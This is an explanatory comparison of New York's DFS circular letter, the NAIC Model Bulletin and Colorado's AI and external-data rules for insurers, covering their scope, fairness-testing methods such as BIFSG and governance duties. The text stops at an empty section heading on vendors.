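# New York's insurance AI circular letter compared with the NAIC Model Bulletin and Colorado's rules

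## What are the three instruments, and whom do they bind?

Insurers in the United States use artificial intelligence (AI) to help decide whom to insure, what to charge and which claims to pay. Three instruments set out most of what state regulators expect of this use. Colorado has a statute, Senate Bill 21-169 (SB21-169), and a rule made under it, Regulation 10-1-1. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which state regulators draft common texts, adopted a Model Bulletin in December 2023 for state insurance departments to issue. The New York State Department of Financial Services (DFS), which regulates the state's insurers, sent the industry Insurance Circular Letter No. 7 in July 2024.

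### Why the states regulate insurance

Each state licenses insurers and oversees their solvency, products and treatment of customers, as the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Financial Services* (2025) explains. Insurance has no federal regulator comparable to the Securities and Exchange Commission. In 1944 the Supreme Court put this arrangement in doubt by holding that insurance is interstate commerce, which Congress may regulate. The NAIC responded with a draft bill, and Congress passed a version of it in 1945. Under that law, according to the NAIC's *McCarran-Ferguson Act* (2024), Congress can still legislate on insurance, but only if it expressly says it is doing so. Health insurance is a partial exception because the federal government has a much larger role in it through Medicare, Medicaid and the Affordable Care Act.

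The chief insurance regulators of the 50 states, the District of Columbia and five territories govern the NAIC, according to the NAIC's letter to Congress (2025). The NAIC cannot legislate, so its model laws have no legal effect until a state enacts them, and the Congressional Research Service calls enactment "a lengthy and uncertain process". Critics fault the 50-state system for duplication and for failing to ensure nondiscriminatory outcomes. In September 2026, the NAIC defended its supervision in a reply to Senator Elizabeth Warren about private credit and Wall Street's influence over insurers, according to Claims Journal's *Insurance Regulators Defend State-Led Model in Reply to Warren* (2026).

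### What makes discrimination unfair

Insurers discriminate in the neutral sense that they sort customers into groups with similar expected losses and charge each group accordingly. *A Fair Pricing Model via Adversarial Learning* (2022) gives the usual reason: an insurer that charged everyone the same would lose its low-risk customers to a competitor with a better offer and be left with the high-risk ones.

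Insurance law forbids only *unfair* discrimination, which ordinarily means treating like risks differently or using a prohibited trait. Under the first rule, two drivers with the same expected losses should pay the same. The model rating laws that the NAIC drafted after 1945 express this rule as a requirement that rates not be "excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory". The prohibited traits vary by place and by line of insurance, and some are prohibited even where they predict losses. *Fairness-Aware Insurance Pricing* (2025) cites the European Union's ban on using gender to set premiums, although gender and age are the two best predictors of death in life insurance. In the United States, every state insurance department broadly prohibits unfair discrimination, according to JD Supra's *Brave New World*, but the details vary by state.

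Large data sets make the second part hard to apply. A model that never receives a customer's race can in effect infer it from neutral-looking variables that correlate with it. *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) points out that deleting the forbidden trait from the inputs may change little.

### How the instruments came about

DFS acted first, issuing a 2019 circular letter on life insurance underwriting (the decision whether to insure someone, and on what terms). Its investigation had found life insurers in New York using credit information, home ownership, education, court data and neighborhood smoking rates in that decision, as well as models that purported to predict an applicant's health from retail purchases, social media use or photographs. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *An Unconventional Circular Letter* (2019), described the letter as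 setting the first specific, substantive requirements from any US regulator on such data in financial services.

Under the 2019 letter's two principles, an insurer had to confirm, without relying on the vendor's word, that a data source did not use prohibited criteria, and it should not use external data unless it could establish that doing so was not unfairly discriminatory. Establishing this required both actuarial support and an explanation of why the data separated higher from lower mortality risk. DFS also told insurers to give rejected applicants the specific reasons for the decision, including the source of the information behind them.

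In 2021, Colorado's legislature addressed the same concern but extended it from life underwriting to most of the insurance business. The findings in Senate Bill 21-169 echo New York's language. DFS had warned that external data could have a "significant potential negative impact" on whether people in protected classes could get life insurance and afford it. Protected classes are groups defined by traits such as race or sex on which the law forbids discrimination. Colorado's findings refer to a "significant negative impact" on the availability and affordability of insurance for the same kinds of groups. The House passed the bill 41 to 23, and the governor signed it on July 6, 2021, according to the legislature's page for *Restrict Insurers' Use Of External Consumer Data* (2021).

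The statute left the details to the state's insurance commissioner, who must consult the industry and consumer representatives and then write rules for each type of insurance. Regulation 10-1-1, on governance, came first. The Colorado Division of Insurance adopted it on September 21, 2023, according to Mayer Brown's *New York State Department of Financial Services Adopts AI Guidance* (2024), and it took effect that November for life insurers only. InsureReinsure's *Colorado Division of Insurance Expands AI Governance and Framework Regulation* (2025) reports that the Division extended it to private passenger auto insurance and health benefit plans on August 20, 2025. The Division's *Notice of Adoption* gives October 15, 2025 as the effective date.

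The NAIC adopted the Model Bulletin on December 4, 2023. DFS published a draft of its new circular letter on January 17, 2024, and the final version on July 11. The new letter incorporates the general duties of the 2019 letter and extends them beyond life insurance.

### Legal force

Only Colorado's two texts are themselves legally binding on insurers. Under the Colorado Division of Insurance's *Amended Regulation 10-1-1*, noncompliance can lead to civil penalties, cease-and-desist orders, and suspension or loss of the license to sell insurance. An insurer that lacks the required documentation violates the regulation even if no customer was harmed.

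A circular letter from New York's DFS changes no law or regulation, as the law firm Debevoise explains in *NYDFS Adopts Final Circular on Use of AI or External Data* (2024). DFS uses such letters to tell insurers how it reads existing law, in this case mainly the ban on unfair discrimination and the rules on corporate governance, internal audit and record-keeping. Another law firm, McDermott, wrote in *NYDFS Proposes Guidance on AI, External Consumer Data Use* that inviting comments on the draft was no substitute for the analysis and debate that go into a statute or regulation.

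Still, few insurers could safely treat the letter as mere advice. Circular letters often indicate what DFS means to enforce, and courts have historically given some deference to its readings of the laws it administers. DFS can also check an insurer's conduct in an examination under section 309 of the New York Insurance Law, or demand a special report under section 308. An insurer that ignored the letter would be betting that DFS had misread the underlying statutes, which is possible. When the 2019 letter appeared, Carlton Fields' *NY DFS Delivers an Icy Blast to Insurers Using External Data Sources* called DFS's views "chilling" and contrasted them with existing New York law.

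The Model Bulletin binds nobody on its own. The NAIC (2023) text has blanks for the state's name and statutory citations, which a state's insurance department fills in before issuing the bulletin itself. Unlike an NAIC model law, the bulletin needs no vote of the legislature. Even once issued, it mostly restates duties that insurers already have. It rests on existing state laws covering unfair trade practices, claims settlement, corporate governance disclosure, property and casualty rates, and market conduct examinations (inspections of how an insurer treats its customers).

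In addition to those laws, a department that issues the bulletin "expects" each insurer to keep a written program for the responsible use of AI systems (an AIS Program). But insurers may show compliance with the law by "alternative means", including practices that differ from those in the bulletin. On that wording, a missing program gives examiners reason to ask hard questions, but it is a violation only if the insurer has also breached one of the underlying laws. Similarly, the Colorado Division of Insurance's *DRAFT Proposed New Bulletin B-10.XXX* states that the division's own bulletins "establish neither binding norms nor finally determine issues or rights".

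### Scope

Colorado's Regulation 10-1-1 has the most legal force of the three instruments but the narrowest reach. It covers three lines of insurance, and its governance duties apply only where an insurer uses *external consumer data and information sources* (ECDIS), such as credit scores or purchasing habits that supplement or replace traditional insurance factors. The Colorado statute is broader than the regulation made under it, so the two need separate columns.

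| | SB21-169 | Regulation 10-1-1 | Model Bulletin | New York circular letter, as Debevoise and Willkie describe it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Legal form** | Statute | Regulation with sanctions | Template for a state department's bulletin | Guidance on existing law |
| **Lines of insurance** | All except title insurance, surety bonds and most commercial policies | Individual life, private passenger auto, health benefit plans | All, for every insurer licensed in an issuing state | All, including some commercial and group policies |
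| **Stages covered** | Marketing, underwriting, pricing, utilization management, reimbursement, claims | Same as the statute | Whole insurance life cycle, from product design to fraud detection | Underwriting and pricing |
| **Technology covered** | Any method under the general ban; ECDIS and models using it under the specific ban | ECDIS, and algorithms and predictive models that use it | AI systems, with or without external data | ECDIS and AI systems, together or separately |
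| **Protected classes** | Race, color, national or ethnic origin, religion, sex, sexual orientation, disability, gender identity, gender expression | Race, in the main governance duty | None named; each state's law applies | Those in Article 26 of the Insurance Law, among them race, color, creed, national origin, sex, marital status, disability, domestic violence victims and past lawful travel |

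SB21-169 contains two bans. The first forbids unfair discrimination on any of the listed traits in any insurance practice, and it doesn't mention technology. The second forbids using ECDIS, or models built on it, in a way that unfairly discriminates, as the statute defines that term. The second ban operates "pursuant to rules adopted by the commissioner", and so far the governance rule, Regulation 10-1-1, covers only the three lines. A Colorado homeowners' insurer is therefore subject to the first ban but has no duties under the regulation. The regulation mainly requires insurers to have a framework for determining whether ECDIS and the models that use it may produce unfair discrimination "with respect to race", which is narrower than the statute's list of traits. However, the regulation's requirement that an insurer's governing principles aim to prevent unfair discrimination is not limited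 to race.

New York's letter applies to nearly every kind of insurer. *NYDFS Adopts Circular Letter on the Use of AI in Insurance* (Alvarez, Baysinger and colleagues, 2024), a client memorandum from the law firm Willkie, lists authorized insurers, health maintenance organizations, nonprofit health and medical insurers, fraternal benefit societies and the New York State Insurance Fund. The letter excludes Medicaid managed care and two other public health programs. According to Newsday, it is relevant to roughly 1,960 companies. How it applies to commercial insurance is less clear. DFS acknowledged that commercial property and casualty policies may not directly affect consumers, but noted that some are sold to sole proprietors, and it left insurers to set their standards of proof by product and use.

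### What counts as external data, and as AI

The New York and Colorado definitions of ECDIS begin with almost the same general description: information that an insurer uses to supplement traditional methods, or to establish "lifestyle indicators" about a person. They differ in how they treat particular kinds of data. New York doesn't list what counts as ECDIS, but it excludes four sources: the information exchange that MIB Group runs for its member insurers, motor vehicle reports, prescription drug data and criminal history searches.

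For all three lines of insurance, Colorado's regulation covers credit scores, shopping and social media habits, location, education, home ownership, licenses held, court records, civil judgments, biometric data and data from internet-connected devices. For life insurers it adds occupation, where the job has no direct relationship to mortality, morbidity or longevity risk. For health plans it excludes a person's medical records. For auto insurers it expressly includes telematics, which is driving data sent by a phone or a device in the car. The Casualty Actuarial Society notes that this brings usage-based auto insurance within the regulation.

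Some data could therefore be ECDIS in one state but not the other. New York's definition excludes criminal history searches, while Colorado's includes court records, which such searches commonly draw on. Both definitions depend on whether the information belongs to traditional underwriting, not on who collected it, so the word "external" is slightly misleading. Colorado's definition even covers risk scores that the insurer derives itself. New York never defines traditional underwriting, on the ground that it involves no ECDIS or AI systems, according to Locke Lord's *New York DFS Issues Circular Letter No. 7*. That reasoning is circular, and it gives insurers little help in classifying a data source that has been in use for years but was never universal.

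The Model Bulletin's central term is "AI System", which it defines as a machine-based system that can, for a given set of objectives, generate predictions, recommendations, content or other output that influences decisions. It does not use the term ECDIS. New York's definition is narrower. The system must perform functions normally associated with human intelligence, such as reasoning or learning, and the insurer must use it to supplement or stand in for traditional underwriting or pricing, or to identify lifestyle indicators for those purposes. In the final letter, DFS added that it meant to cover such systems whether or not they use ECDIS, a clarification that Debevoise singled out as very important. Colorado's regulation does not define AI. It refers to algorithms and predictive models, and covers them only when they use external data.

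### One claims tool under three instruments

Suppose a car insurer uses an AI tool to settle repair claims. The customer sends photographs of the damage, and the tool recommends a payment. The tool was trained on the insurer's own past claims and uses no credit score, driving record or other external data.

The Model Bulletin plainly covers the tool in states that have issued the bulletin, because the tool produces recommendations that influence decisions, and the bulletin lists claim administration and payment among the activities an insurer's AIS Program should address. New York's circular letter does not cover the tool, because settling a claim is neither underwriting nor pricing. Colorado's Regulation 10-1-1 covers both the line of insurance and the activity, but its governance duties do not apply to the tool because the tool uses no ECDIS. If the insurer uses no ECDIS anywhere in its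 business, it need only give the Division a signed statement saying so.

Other laws still cover the tool in both states. Colorado's general ban forbids the insurer to discriminate unfairly by race or sex in managing claims, and New York's existing insurance statutes still apply. The insurer avoids only each state's specific instrument and the documentation that goes with it. If the insurer lets the tool consult the customer's telematics record to check how fast the car was moving before the crash, Regulation 10-1-1 applies to it in Colorado, but New York's letter still does not.

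## What fairness testing does each one require?

New York's DFS expects insurers to work through a set sequence of assessments before they use external data or an AI system. The NAIC's Model Bulletin encourages testing and leaves the method to the insurer. Colorado's Division of Insurance has drafted the most specific test, with numeric triggers, but has not adopted it.

### New York's proxy assessment and three steps

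DFS starts with the data that goes into a decision. In the *proxy assessment*, an insurer evaluates how closely each external source correlates with membership in a protected class. Purchase records, for example, might indicate a customer's religion. If the insurer finds such a correlation, it must consider whether a legitimate business necessity requires using the data. The draft letter was stricter and, according to Mayer Brown, would have required insurers to demonstrate that their external data was not a proxy for unlawful discrimination. Alvarez and colleagues at Willkie write that insurers should still demonstrate this under the final letter, so a cautious insurer would keep enough evidence to satisfy the stricter reading.

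The insurer then assesses outcomes:

1. It checks whether the data or AI system has a disproportionate adverse effect on similarly situated customers or on members of a protected class. If the figures show no such effect on their face, the assessment ends here.
2. If they do, the insurer looks for a legitimate, lawful and fair rationale. Without one, it must change how it uses the data or system and start again.
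3. Even with a rationale, the insurer searches for a *less discriminatory alternative*, meaning another variable or method that would reasonably meet its business needs with a smaller effect on the protected class. It documents the search. If it finds an alternative, it switches and returns to step 1. If it finds none, it repeats the search at least once a year.

The sequence resembles disparate-impact analysis in US employment law, under which a practice can be unlawful because of its effects even if nobody intended them. A sound actuarial reason is therefore not enough for DFS. If two models predict deaths about equally well and one turns away fewer Black applicants, the insurer should use that one. It is less clear what the insurer should do if the fairer model is slightly less accurate, since an alternative need only meet the insurer's needs "reasonably".

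Insurers should test an AI system before putting it into production, at regular intervals afterward, and whenever they materially change the system or its data. Alvarez and colleagues find the pre-use assessment notable because other rules prohibit discriminatory outcomes but don't require insurers to show in advance that there will be none.

DFS encourages insurers to use several statistical measures. According to Mayer Brown, these include a ratio comparing approval rates, a ratio comparing the odds of denial, Z-tests and T-tests for statistical significance, marginal effects, standardized differences between group averages, and an analysis of what drives a disparity. DFS sets no numeric threshold for any of them, so each insurer decides what counts as disproportionate for its product. The insurer must also be able to explain how the system works and why the external data is logically connected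 to a person's risk.

DFS does not expect insurers to collect new data on protected traits. They test only for classes whose membership they already know or can reasonably infer by accepted statistical methods, which limits the numerical testing considerably. An insurer often knows an applicant's sex and can estimate race from a name and address, but it has no comparable way to identify victims of domestic violence, whom New York law also protects. DFS mentions one method of inferring race, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), without endorsing it.

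### The Model Bulletin and the word "bias"

The NAIC Model Bulletin encourages insurers to test their AI systems for errors and bias, and the resulting decisions for potential unfair discrimination. It does not prescribe a method, metric or threshold.

Insurance trade groups objected to the word "bias" when the NAIC was adopting the text in December 2023. "Unfair discrimination" is an established term in insurance law, but "bias" has no settled legal meaning there, and statisticians use it for any systematic error, including one that harms no protected class. An insurer could therefore read the bulletin to mean that it should look for more than the law forbids. This probably matters little in practice, since the passage only encourages testing.

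### Colorado's definition and draft test

Under the definition that the Colorado General Assembly wrote into SB21-169, unfair discrimination includes the use of external data, or of a model built on it, when three conditions hold together:

- The data or model correlates with a protected trait.
- Its use results in a disproportionately negative outcome for people with that trait.
- The negative outcome "exceeds the reasonable correlation to the underlying insurance practice", including losses and underwriting costs.

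Because of the last condition, the use does not meet this definition if an insurer denies one group more often only because that group has correspondingly higher expected losses. The legislature did not explain how to measure a "reasonable correlation". It told the insurance commissioner to write rules by which insurers could show, "to the extent practicable", that they had tested for unfair discrimination. It also said that insurers need not ask customers for their race or other protected traits, so a test by race has to rely on estimates.

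The Colorado Division of Insurance released its draft testing regulation on September 27, 2023, according to Mayer Brown's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulation on AI Testing for Life Insurers* (2023). The draft covers only life insurance underwriting, and only race and ethnicity. Its full text, *Concerning Quantitative Testing of External Consumer Data and Information Sources*, sets out each calculation.

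An insurer would first estimate whether each applicant is Hispanic, Black, Asian Pacific Islander or White, using Bayesian Improved First Name Surname Geocoding (BIFSG). The method extends BISG by adding first names:

P(race | surname, first name, area) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(first name | race) × P(area | race)

The calculation starts with the racial makeup of everyone who has the applicant's surname, usually from census tables. It then gives more weight to groups in which the first name is common and to groups with a larger share of their members living in the applicant's area, and rescales the probabilities so they add up to one. The method assumes that surname, first name and area are unrelated among people of the same race. This is not quite true, because relatives who share a surname often live near each other.

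Next, the insurer would test its approvals by fitting a logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, with estimated race as a variable. It could control for policy type, face amount (the sum the policy pays out), age, gender and tobacco use. The insurer would have to test further if the approval rate for Hispanic, Black or Asian Pacific Islander applicants differed from the White rate by 5 percentage points or more, with a p-value below .05. A p-value below .05 means that chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one observed less than one time in twenty.

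The insurer would test premiums in a similar way, using a linear regression on the premium per $1,000 of face amount. It would check whether each group's premiums differ from those of White policyholders by a statistically significant amount, but would measure the size of the difference against the average for all policies. The insurer would test further if a group paid at least 5% more than that average.

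The further testing would look for the variables responsible. The insurer would fit one model with all its external and traditional variables and a second that adds estimated race, then compare the coefficients (the weight each model gives each variable). If a credit score counts for less once race is added, some of its earlier weight probably came from its correlation with race. Under the draft, if the coefficient of any external variable differs between the two models, the variable and the algorithm using it are "deemed" unfairly discriminatory, and the insurer must immediately take reasonable steps to fix this.

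The draft sets no minimum size or particular direction for that difference. It also does not require insurers to compare the gap in approvals or premiums with deaths or claims. An insurer could therefore fail the draft test without meeting the last condition of the statute's definition.

### How the metric shapes the verdict

Suppose a hypothetical insurer, A, approves 90% of White applicants and 83% of Black applicants after adjusting for the draft's control variables, a gap of 7 percentage points. The *adverse impact ratio* is the Black approval rate divided by the White approval rate, 83/90, or 0.92. The *denial odds ratio* is the odds of denial for Black applicants (17 to 83) divided by the odds for White applicants (10 to 90), or about 1.84.

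A second invented insurer, B, approves 99% of White applicants and 95% of Black applicants.

| | Insurer A: 90% and 83% | Insurer B: 99% and 95% |
|---|---|---|
| **Gap in approval rates** | 7 points | 4 points |
| **Colorado draft, if the gap is statistically significant** | Further testing | No further testing |
| **Adverse impact ratio** | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| **Denial odds ratio** | 1.84 | 5.21 |

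Some analysts compare the adverse impact ratio with a four-fifths benchmark from US employment guidance, which treats a selection rate below 80% of the most successful group's rate as a sign of adverse impact. Neither New York nor Colorado has adopted this benchmark for insurance, and both insurers would pass it easily. Insurer B rejects Black applicants five times as often as White applicants, yet it looks better than insurer A on both the gap and the ratio.

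The result under the Colorado draft also depends on sample size. If insurer A had 100 applicants in each group, a simple comparison would give a p-value of about .15, and the draft would require nothing more. With 1,000 in each group and the same approval rates, the p-value would fall far below .001. In New York, insurer A could report an adverse impact ratio of 0.92 and conclude there was no disproportionate effect. DFS encourages insurers to use several measures, which makes that conclusion harder to defend but does not rule it out.

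### Objections to the Colorado draft

The draft's weakest part is its comparison of coefficients. The American Academy of Actuaries (2023) pointed out that adding a variable to a regression often changes the existing coefficients, because the model estimates them jointly. The coefficient of almost any external variable that correlates with race would shift at least slightly. An insurer that crossed the 5-point threshold would therefore almost certainly find something it had to fix, whether or not the variable caused the gap.

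The Academy also objected to relying on p-values, because even small gaps become statistically significant in very large samples. Small insurers and fraternal societies, on the other hand, may have too few applicants of each race to detect a large gap. The Academy did not propose its own threshold.

The Academy also asked why the Division had left health history out of the control variables. If applicants in one group have more serious illnesses on average, the first regression will show a gap even if the external data did not contribute to it. The later stage includes traditional underwriting factors, but by then the insurer is already looking for a variable that caused the gap. The draft's broad policy types create a similar problem. "Permanent" insurance includes both whole life and universal life, which are priced differently, and both fully underwritten policies and those sold with few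 medical questions. If racial groups buy these products in different proportions, a difference between products could appear in the regression as a difference in treatment.

The American Council of Life Insurers (ACLI), a trade association, presented its own version on June 17, 2024 (Alvarez, Baysinger and colleagues, 2025, *Colorado Division of Insurance Adopts Amended AI Governance Regulation*). It began with a screening test and let insurers choose how to infer race. The American Academy of Actuaries (2024) welcomed that flexibility but questioned whether a regression was needed as a starting point. It also questioned whether Colorado had enough life insurance applications for significant results once insurers separated them by product and underwriting method. Some terms in the ACLI version were also unclear. The Academy asked what "model outcome" meant in the formulas, since using an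 outcome that already reflected the control variables would count them twice.

After a public meeting that September, the American Academy of Actuaries agreed with participants that life insurance premiums are generally a poor outcome to test because they depend on many factors outside the models. It asked ACLI to revise the proposal and again asked for provisions on sample size.

### How often BIFSG is wrong

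The Academy's first objection was that BIFSG results can depend on which census an insurer uses and on whether it assigns each person to a single group or works with probabilities. The Colorado draft enters race as "dummy variables", which normally take only the values 0 and 1, so it seems to call for assigning each person to a single group.

Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, tested such labels on 1.85 million North Carolina voters who had reported their own race. They gave each voter the label that BIFSG rated most probable. Of the voters labeled Black, 74% were Black. But the method correctly labeled only about 65% of all Black voters and labeled 32% of all Black voters White. In an earlier paper, *Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics With Probabilistic Protected Features* (2023), a mix of BIFSG and simpler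 methods with a 50% cutoff identified only about 30–50% of Black voters across six states, although overall accuracy was 80–90%.

Xin and colleagues then matched the North Carolina voters with average car insurance premiums for their ZIP code, age and gender. Premiums for voters who reported being Black averaged $2.66 a month more than for those who reported being White. Mislabeling alone would have shrunk this gap to $1.71. About 22% of the people labeled Black were White, which lowered the average premium for that group, and about 11% of those labeled White were Black, which raised the average for theirs.

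Yet when the researchers ran the regression on the premiums themselves, the labels produced a gap of $3.42, larger than the true one. BIFSG tends to assign people to the most common group in their ZIP code, so its errors follow geography. Premiums also vary by ZIP code, so the labels pick up some of the effect of location. After the researchers controlled for age and gender, the gap was still larger with the labels ($3.26) than with reported race ($2.55).

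The study's premiums were ZIP-code averages for one standard driver, so location played a much larger role than it would in life insurance approvals. The distortion in those approvals could be smaller or in the opposite direction. Income can also affect the measured gap. *STRATA* (2025) cites research that found BISG, the version without first names, had a 15.1% error rate among Florida voters and often labeled minority residents of affluent neighborhoods White. If Black residents of those neighborhoods are also more likely to be approved, removing them from the Black group would make the approval gap look larger than it is.

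### The case for testing anyway

Insurers that don't collect data on race need some estimate of it to test for racial disparities. Much of the error in these estimates comes from assigning each person to a single group, which insurers can avoid by using the underlying probabilities instead. *ℓBISG* (2026) explains that these probabilities can give unbiased estimates of a disparity under two conditions. The probabilities must be calibrated, so that about 70% of the people given a 70% chance of being Black are Black. And among people of the same race and location, a person's name must be unrelated to the outcome.

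The choice of estimator still matters. One common approach counts an applicant with a 70% chance of being Black as 0.7 of a Black applicant. *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (Fisher, Lesnik and Schäfer, 2025) shows that this is generally biased, because race is related to loan approval in ways that names and addresses do not capture. The paper instead uses a regression on the probabilities, and improves the probabilities by leaving out location and accounting for income. In a partly simulated test on 2023 mortgage data from Los Angeles, these changes cut the typical error in the Black-White adverse impact ratio from 10.6 to 2.2 percentage points. An error of 10.6 points is larger than the gap between insurer A's result of 0.92 and parity at 1.0, but an error of 2.2 points is not. Results may differ for insurance data, and *Productionized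 Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (2026) cautions that errors in BISG can affect the final estimate even in a system built to use probabilities.

Xin and colleagues conclude that regulators should treat proxy tests as a diagnostic tool, not a definitive measure of discrimination. They also suggest that a trusted third party could hold data on race and run the tests without sharing that data with the insurer. Their evidence supports using BIFSG to identify what an insurer should investigate, but not to establish that a variable is unlawful. The Colorado draft uses it for both purposes. In New York, a disparity found with estimated race leads to further inquiry, and the insurer can still offer a legitimate rationale for it.

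### What Colorado requires now

Regulation 10-1-1 requires insurers to describe their quantitative testing in annual reports to the Division. Because the Division had not adopted a testing rule, it waived this requirement for life insurers in October 2024 through Bulletin B-10.004. The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Revised Bulletin No. B-10.004* (2025) limited the waiver to the reports due in December 2024 and December 2025, so later reports must include the description.

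The Division dropped that deadline when it reissued the bulletin on June 10, 2026. According to *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004*, a notice from the compliance firm ResourcePro, the waiver now also covers private passenger auto insurers and health benefit plans. Each line of insurance keeps the waiver until the Division adopts testing rules for that line. The rest of Regulation 10-1-1 still applies, so insurers in all three lines must look for unfair discrimination by race and correct any they find. For now, they have to choose the statistical test themselves.

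## What must an insurer's governance and vendor oversight include?

Insurers must also decide who in the company is responsible for its models, what records to keep, and how closely to monitor the vendors that supply data and software. The three instruments agree on most of these duties. They differ more in how regulators check compliance and in what insurers must tell their customers.

### Governance, point by point

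The table's New York column draws on Alvarez and colleagues and on Debevoise, and the other two columns draw on the texts of the Colorado Division of Insurance and the NAIC. *Model drift* is the decline in a model's performance as the data it is used on diverges from the data it was trained on.

| | New York circular letter | Regulation 10-1-1 | Model Bulletin |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Board** | Oversees; may delegate to a committee or senior management, with regular reports back | Board or a board committee oversees | Senior managers answer to the board or a committee |
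| **Senior management** | Runs day-to-day implementation | Sets and monitors strategy; receives regular reports on performance and risk | Develops and oversees the AIS Program; sets AI strategy |
| **Cross-functional committee** | Suggested | Required | Suggested |
| **Written policies** | Yes, with yearly approval | Yes, with a yearly review of the whole framework | Yes, with no set interval |
| **Inventory** | AI systems in use, in development and recently retired | External data and models in use, with versions, purposes and outputs | Predictive models |
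| **Internal audit** | Seven tasks | Not mentioned | Part of the program, without a task list |
| **Model drift** | Output tests at least yearly | Ongoing monitoring | Assessment where appropriate |
| **Training** | Fitted to each person's responsibilities, with a check on completion | Ongoing | Ongoing |
| **Complaints** | A system for handling them, with records | A documented process | No specific duty |

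Everything in the Colorado column is mandatory. Under the Model Bulletin, an insurer "should consider addressing" committees, training and chains of command, and may rely on existing structures. Colorado's committee also includes marketing and customer service staff where applicable, but New York's suggested list omits them, presumably because the letter covers only underwriting and pricing.

DFS declined to change the board's role after comments on its draft. According to Mayer Brown, it said that boards are responsible for the overall outcome but not for day-to-day implementation, and that this was its long-standing approach. DFS also expects "effective challenge", meaning that people independent of a model's developers question their work. It wants insurers to consider the combined risk of all their models as well as the risk of each. For example, an error in one vendor's address data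 that does little harm in a single model might do much more across six.

### Internal audit and yearly review in New York

DFS sets out how insurers' existing internal audit duties apply to AI and external data. On the list that Alvarez and colleagues give, auditors would:

- verify that acceptable policies exist and that staff follow them
- verify records of AI use, check that validations happen on time, and check that controls make up for any weaknesses in validation
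- assess whether documentation is accurate and complete
- evaluate how the insurer sets and monitors internal controls, such as limits on a system's use
- assess supporting systems and the reliability of the data
- look for biases in the data that could lead to unlawful discrimination
- assess whether the board and senior managers receive enough information to tell if the company is staying within its chosen limits for model risk

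Debevoise describes these as tasks an audit "may include", so an insurer can probably scale them to its risks. Searching for bias will be the hardest task for many audit departments, because it takes statistical skill and overlaps with fairness testing that other staff have already done.

The board, or senior management if the board has delegated the job, also reviews and approves the written policies at least once a year. A December 2024 Colorado draft would have replaced that state's yearly review with one required only after a material change or a new use of external data, but the Division restored the annual review in the final text, according to Debevoise's *Colorado Approves Extension of AI Regulation to Health and Auto Insurers* (2025).

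### Proportionality in the Model Bulletin

The Model Bulletin sets no minimum size for an AIS Program. An insurer's controls should match its own assessment of the risk that its AI systems pose to consumers. The NAIC text names five factors for that assessment:

1. the nature of the decisions that the system makes or supports
2. the type and degree of potential harm to consumers
3. the extent to which humans take part in the final decision
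4. how transparent and explainable the outcome is to the consumer
5. how much the insurer relies on data, models and systems from third parties

A vendor's model that declines life insurance applicants without human review would need strong controls on nearly every factor, while a tool that sorts incoming mail would need very few.

Two definitions narrow the rule. The degree of harm is defined as the severity of the "adverse economic impact" on a consumer, which describes an inflated premium better than delayed surgery. The outcomes that the program should guard against are only those that violate insurance standards, which excludes harsh but lawful decisions. Because insurers assess their own risk, examiners may ask how an insurer matched its program to that risk.

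DFS similarly wants an approach that is reasonable for the insurer's business and for the complexity and materiality of the risks. Debevoise doubts that this flexibility extends to testing, because a risk-based approach should exempt low-risk uses from detailed quantitative tests and the letter's testing provisions arguably don't allow that. Colorado also calls its framework "risk-based", but a small insurer that uses external data can only write shorter policies. It must still have every component that applies to its line, as every other such insurer must.

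### Colorado's components and the rule on denied care

The Colorado Division of Insurance lists 14 components. Besides those in the table, an insurer needs:

- governing principles that state its values and objectives
- a method for ranking the risks of its data and models, with reasonable consideration of their effects on customers
- an explanation of each material change to the inventory
- a description of its fairness testing, which the Division has waived for now
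- a description of how it selects vendors

Since 2025, the insurer's policies have also had to ensure that external data is "credible, relevant, and appropriate" for its purpose. The Division dropped some broader proposals. Faegre Drinker's *Colorado Division of Insurance Expands AI-Related Governance and Risk Management Obligations* (2025) reports that an earlier draft would have removed the words limiting the framework to race and required a documented evaluation of external data for statistical bias and representativeness.

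The remaining component applies only to health plans. Patients or their doctors often have to ask the insurer to authorize treatment before or during it. If external data, or a model using it, informs a decision to modify or deny such a request, a health care provider acting for the insurer must be "ultimately responsible" for the decision. The rule does not apply to approvals, so a model can approve requests without a provider taking responsibility.

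This rule assigns responsibility to a provider but doesn't state that the provider must examine each file before the denial goes out. Alvarez and colleagues read it as requiring a "human-in-the-loop" in coverage decisions, which is stricter than the text. Medical records are not external data for health plans, so the rule doesn't cover a model that recommends denials from them alone, although other laws may.

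### What each regulator gets to see

Colorado requires every covered insurer that uses external data to submit a report. The report is limited to ten pages, including an executive summary, and must address 13 of the 14 components. It lists the title and qualifications of each person responsible for compliance and the requirements that person handles, but names are optional. An officer signs the report and attests that the insurer complies. If the insurer can't attest, it must submit a corrective action plan.

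Life insurers have filed this report each December since 2024. Auto and health insurers had a progress report due on December 1, 2025. They had until July 1, 2026, to put the full framework in place and file their first compliance report, which is then due every year. The Division can also ask any of these insurers for the underlying documents.

In Colorado, an insurer that uses no external data files a signed statement saying so by December 1 each year. The Division of Insurance's *Revised Bulletin No. B-10.001* (2025) lets the insurer choose the format but requires the statement to be unambiguous and each company in a group to file separately. An insurer that later decides to use external data must first file the compliance report.

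Neither New York nor the Model Bulletin requires an equivalent yearly filing. Insurers keep the records and produce them on request or in an examination. Under the NAIC text, examiners may ask for the written AIS Program, evidence that the insurer adopted it, a list of AI systems the program does not cover, and the data sources and validation results for a particular model. The NAIC's model law on corporate governance disclosure, which already requires an annual filing, also applies to the parts of an insurer's governance that deal with AI.

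The Colorado report shows the Division which companies admit to a problem, but it relies on the insurer's own account and is too short to show how a model works. An examiner can learn much more by requesting documents, but only from the insurers the department chooses to examine. Confidentiality also differs between the states. According to Alvarez and colleagues, DFS does not promise to keep submissions confidential, so an insurer should request an exception from New York's freedom of information law when it submits documents.

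### Vendors

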